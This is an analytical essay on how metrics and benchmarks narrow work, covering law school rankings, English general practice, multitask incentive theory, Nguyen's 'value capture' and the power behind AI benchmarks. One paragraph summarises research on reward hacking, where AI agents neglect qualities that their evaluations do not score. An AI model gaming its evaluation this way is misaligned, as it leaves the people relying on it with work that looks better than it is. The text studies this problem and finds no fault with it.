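*U.S. News* applied one formula to every law school, so a school that trained lawyers for public service could fall in the rankings for pursuing that purpose. The nurse who returned to the asthma template after a patient mentioned her divorce is a smaller example. The evidence that local purposes drop out is fairly strong, because people could name both the purpose and the rule that left it out.

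In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) doubts that a better metric would solve the problem, because the uniformity that makes a metric useful to a large institution also makes it a poor fit for particular people.

Rubrics for professional work are a partial exception. Physicians wrote many of HealthBench's criteria to apply to only one conversation each, and the maintainers behind FrontierCode could include rules that mattered only in their own project. The scores are uniform even though the criteria vary from case to case. Writing such criteria takes experts a lot of time. Nguyen is probably right about easily collected metrics that cover a whole country, but less clearly right about rubrics that an expert has time to write for one case.

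### People who never enter the count

The phone lines provide the clearest evidence, because government watchdogs counted the missing callers. The IRS's "level of service" measure left out most of the calls taxpayers made. The same thing probably happens with commercial chatbots, but nobody knows how many customers who stopped replying had given up.

Excluding people from a measure can be sensible. Some of the patients whom English doctors excluded from treatment indicators were dying and would have gained nothing from meeting the target. An outsider can't tell whether a patient was neglected without knowing why that patient was excluded.

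Counting can also include people who were previously left out. Every Texas student who takes the reading test now writes an essay and gets a mark for it, which the state might not have paid for without the scoring engine. At Orme Dam, the planners left the Yavapai out of their reports until a law required a formal comparison.

### Understanding

Alpöge released a proof while saying that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it, which is very direct evidence of a loss of understanding. Most of the other evidence shows only that graders don't check for understanding. ImpactBench, for example, scores an AI tutor's behaviour without testing whether anyone learns from it.

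Mathematics also provides the best counterevidence. Lean helped Fukui find the mistake in his proof, and Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues soon worked through the Unique Games proof with help from an AI model. The loss may be brief for famous theorems, but it could last much longer for results that no expert has time to study.

### Ten hours of work

The standard economic explanation for such losses is that people put their effort where the reward is. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Supporters of such pay expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

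Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between measured and unmeasured work, and the value of the teaching is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. Then neither kind of work is worth much without the other.

| Situation | Measured work (the score) | Unmeasured work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even split | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| The teacher pursues the score | 8 | 2 | 16 |
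| The teacher neglects measured work | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| The teacher works two extra hours, all on measured work | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| A machine turns one hour into eight hours' worth of measured work | 8 | 9 | 72 |

Moving from an even split to 8 and 2 raises the score by 60% and lowers the value by 36%. But a teacher who starts at 2 and 8 has been neglecting basic skills, and a reward that brings the split to 5 and 5 raises both the score and the value. English general practice may have been in that position before 2004, when fewer than half of the records of patients with chronic lung disease showed whether the patient smoked. A reward can also get people to work longer, as in the fourth row.

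The last row is the hopeful case for AI, but it depends on the employer leaving the other nine hours alone. An employer who sees only the score has a reason to ask for more of the measured work in that time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract can be a fixed sum with no bonus, even when part of the work can be measured. In their example, a customer can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured qualities are essential and compete with punctuality for the same hours, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. The result assumes that builders will do some work without a bonus, and will divide their time as the customer asks when the pay is the same either way.

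The model also shows when rewarding the measured task is a good idea. If the measurement is exact and both kinds of work get done, the best reward for each unit of measured work is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder unmeasured work becomes for the worker when measured work increases, and C₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and C₂₂ is 2, the best reward is 1 when the two tasks compete (C₁₂ = 1) and 5 when measured work makes unmeasured work easier (C₁₂ = −1). Keeping a list of diabetic patients is an example of the second case, because it makes those patients easier for a practice to look after.

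Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Some organisations already do something similar with machines. Scale AI uses programs for the rubric items that programs can check reliably, and Texas sends unusual essays to people.

Wang and Huang (2026) extend the argument to AI models in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its evaluation and partly on what the designer wants. If the two count equally, a quality outside the evaluation gets half the weight the designer would give it. They prove that such an agent will put too little effort into these qualities, and that the problem grows as agents use more tools. Five tools can interact in 10 pairs and 20 tools in 190, and each pair that interacts also needs checking. Developers who add a fixed number of checks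 per tool will therefore cover a shrinking share of what needs to be checked.

The proof defines "too little" relative to an ideal agent with the same resources, so it doesn't show that evaluation makes the neglected qualities worse than they would be without it. A stronger model could also improve on every quality while still neglecting some relative to that ideal. This fits the coding evidence, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests didn't score.

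If incentives are the main cause, behaviour should change when a reward is introduced and change back when it is removed. General practice provides something close to an experiment, since researchers studied checks of body mass index both when the payment for them ended and when it returned, and concluded that the payments had caused the changes. The IRS also fits this explanation, because it kept staff waiting by the phones at the expense of letters, which its target didn't cover.

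### When people adopt the measure as their aim

Nguyen thinks that incentives don't fully explain why some qualities drop out. He defines value capture as adopting a value from outside, such as an institution's metric, without adapting it to one's own circumstances. One of his relatives went on holiday with two friends who wore step counters. Although nobody was paying them to walk, the friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal.

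Someone can use a step counter without being captured by it. Nguyen's test is whether they check from time to time that the count still serves their original purpose, and change or drop it if it doesn't. OpenAI passed this test when it audited SWE-bench Verified and stopped reporting scores on it.

In what Nguyen calls application capture, the form of capture that is hardest to spot, people go on describing their values as they always did. An academic may sincerely say that the point of research is truth and wisdom, yet judge every article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen describes something close to this in his own career. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), an interview about his book *The Score*, he says he began chasing journal rankings in graduate school and became so bored and miserable that he almost left philosophy. He also recalls a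 pastor whose church kept an internal leaderboard of baptism rates. The pastor noticed he was writing livelier sermons to attract more people and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth.

Value capture predicts that people will pursue a measure even where it brings no reward, and keep pursuing it after the reward ends. The behaviour of English and Scottish doctors mostly doesn't fit this prediction. Recorded care fell when the payments tied to the indicators stopped, which would be surprising if doctors had come to see the indicators as the purpose of medicine.

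Nguyen's main example is law school applicants. He accepts that incentives can explain the administrators' behaviour, since they had to respond to the ranking whatever they valued. But he cites Espeland and Sauder's study of online discussions, where most applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake. Frye and Ryan, however, found applicants largely indifferent to changes in rank, and an applicant whose values had been captured by the ranking should care about even a small change. Applicants also have practical reasons to care about rank, because employers do.

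A better test is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, its creators published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to raise their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Incentives can't easily explain that unless prestige counts as a reward, in which case the two explanations become very hard to separate.

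Nguyen also describes a milder process, value swamping, in which people help set the target and it still comes out narrow. To defend their departments, humanities staff at his university agreed to push for 5% more posts and a more diverse faculty. He would have liked to include creativity, but nobody could think of a way to track it over the years. Value swamping fits English general practice better than value capture does. Doctors negotiated the indicators and widely accepted them, but the indicators still left out continuity of care.

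### Easy work goes first

Incentives and value capture both change how people do a job. Selection could narrow work even if nobody changes how they work. If verifier's law is right, developers first automate tasks that are easy to score, and other work may then lose money and attention. Those losses should appear in comparisons between kinds of work, even if each job looks unchanged to the people doing it.

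In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. The researchers estimated that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but these fields accounted for 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples, respectively. Interpersonal skills, which most jobs need, were largely absent.

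Management is among the most valuable areas of work, so low economic value can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think researchers chose what was convenient, including tasks with easily verifiable rewards. That is plausible, but AI researchers may also have favored programming because they write software themselves and know what a good programming task looks like, or because better programming can help with many other kinds of work. The comparison covers only benchmarks, so it doesn't show that managers or lawyers have lost anything.

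*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million papers published since 1980. It used a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods, placed papers on a mathematical map of topics, and compared how widely samples of AI-assisted and other papers were spread. The AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. They clustered where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had little personal reason to stop using it.

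The study supports selection, but only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so it can't show that science as a whole narrowed. Most of the period it covers came before large language models. A field can also have plentiful data without having an automatic score, although a field with neither is hard to automate.

The claim that other work loses money is much less certain, and Catalini and colleagues predict the opposite. They expect pay for measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing, even if the work once required a lot of training. Money would then move to whatever stays scarce, such as checking results, taking responsibility for them, and human connection. They also warn that a firm that automates routine tasks may later run out of people who can check the machines, because junior staff learn by doing those tasks.

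The cases give some support to both predictions. Texas cut thousands of temporary markers and lost the people who used to notice odd essays, while AI companies now pay for a great deal of expert judgement. But OpenAI turns its physicians' reviews into rubrics. This fits another of the economists' predictions, the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts earn money by supplying the knowledge that will train their replacements. Even if the demand for unmeasured judgement is real, it may not last.

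Gaps in past measurement can also limit what machines learn. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score' Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of algorithms that predict student success and optimise for graduation rates. These algorithms don't capture whether students became more curious or creative.

### Who decides what counts

The three explanations leave out who chooses the measure. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that AI benchmarks are a form of power. A few wealthy institutions create the best-known ones, and other researchers have to compete on them to win recognition. Small laboratories help to raise the scores, but large companies are better placed to turn the improvements into products. Researchers who work on less widely used languages get little credit, because most popular benchmarks test only English. The public has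 to take the results on trust.

Branford and Kraft base this on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, which includes harm that ordinary practices cause without anyone intending it. But they also describe some questionable conduct. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and agreed with its creator, Epoch AI, to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. They also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had either no definition of what they were meant to measure or a contested one.

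"Oppression" is a strong word for a researcher's missed citations, and the paper has little evidence of what the field would have studied under different benchmarks. The point about control is better supported, and it applies well beyond benchmarks. Law schools, doctors, school districts and software buyers were able to challenge a score because they were organised or paying, while patients, students, customers and callers mostly depended on someone else to do it for them.

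Defenders of scoring can reply that unscored judgement also favours some people's values, but less visibly. The teachers who marked the same English paper for Starch and Elliott in 1912 disagreed widely, and a student with a low mark would have had no rule to cite. Schmer-Galunder, who wants AI developers to learn from anthropologists' rich descriptions of social life, concedes that anthropology built its most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration. Its scholars imposed their own categories on other peoples without using numbers.

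99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts Nguyen's example of policing in New York. Clear figures on arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption and bias, but officers later learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Nguyen admits that he learned the story from *The Wire*, a television drama, so it illustrates the reply but is weak evidence for it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen told Science Friday that metrics provide clear, unbiased counts but miss whatever needs judgement. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs shared standards, but they want more people to help set them and more modest claims to be made for each benchmark.

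A published rule gives people something definite to object to, but only those with enough power can change it, and they may use that power mainly for themselves. The law schools' boycott, for example, won the schools a concession on school-funded fellowships but may have left applicants with low test scores worse off.
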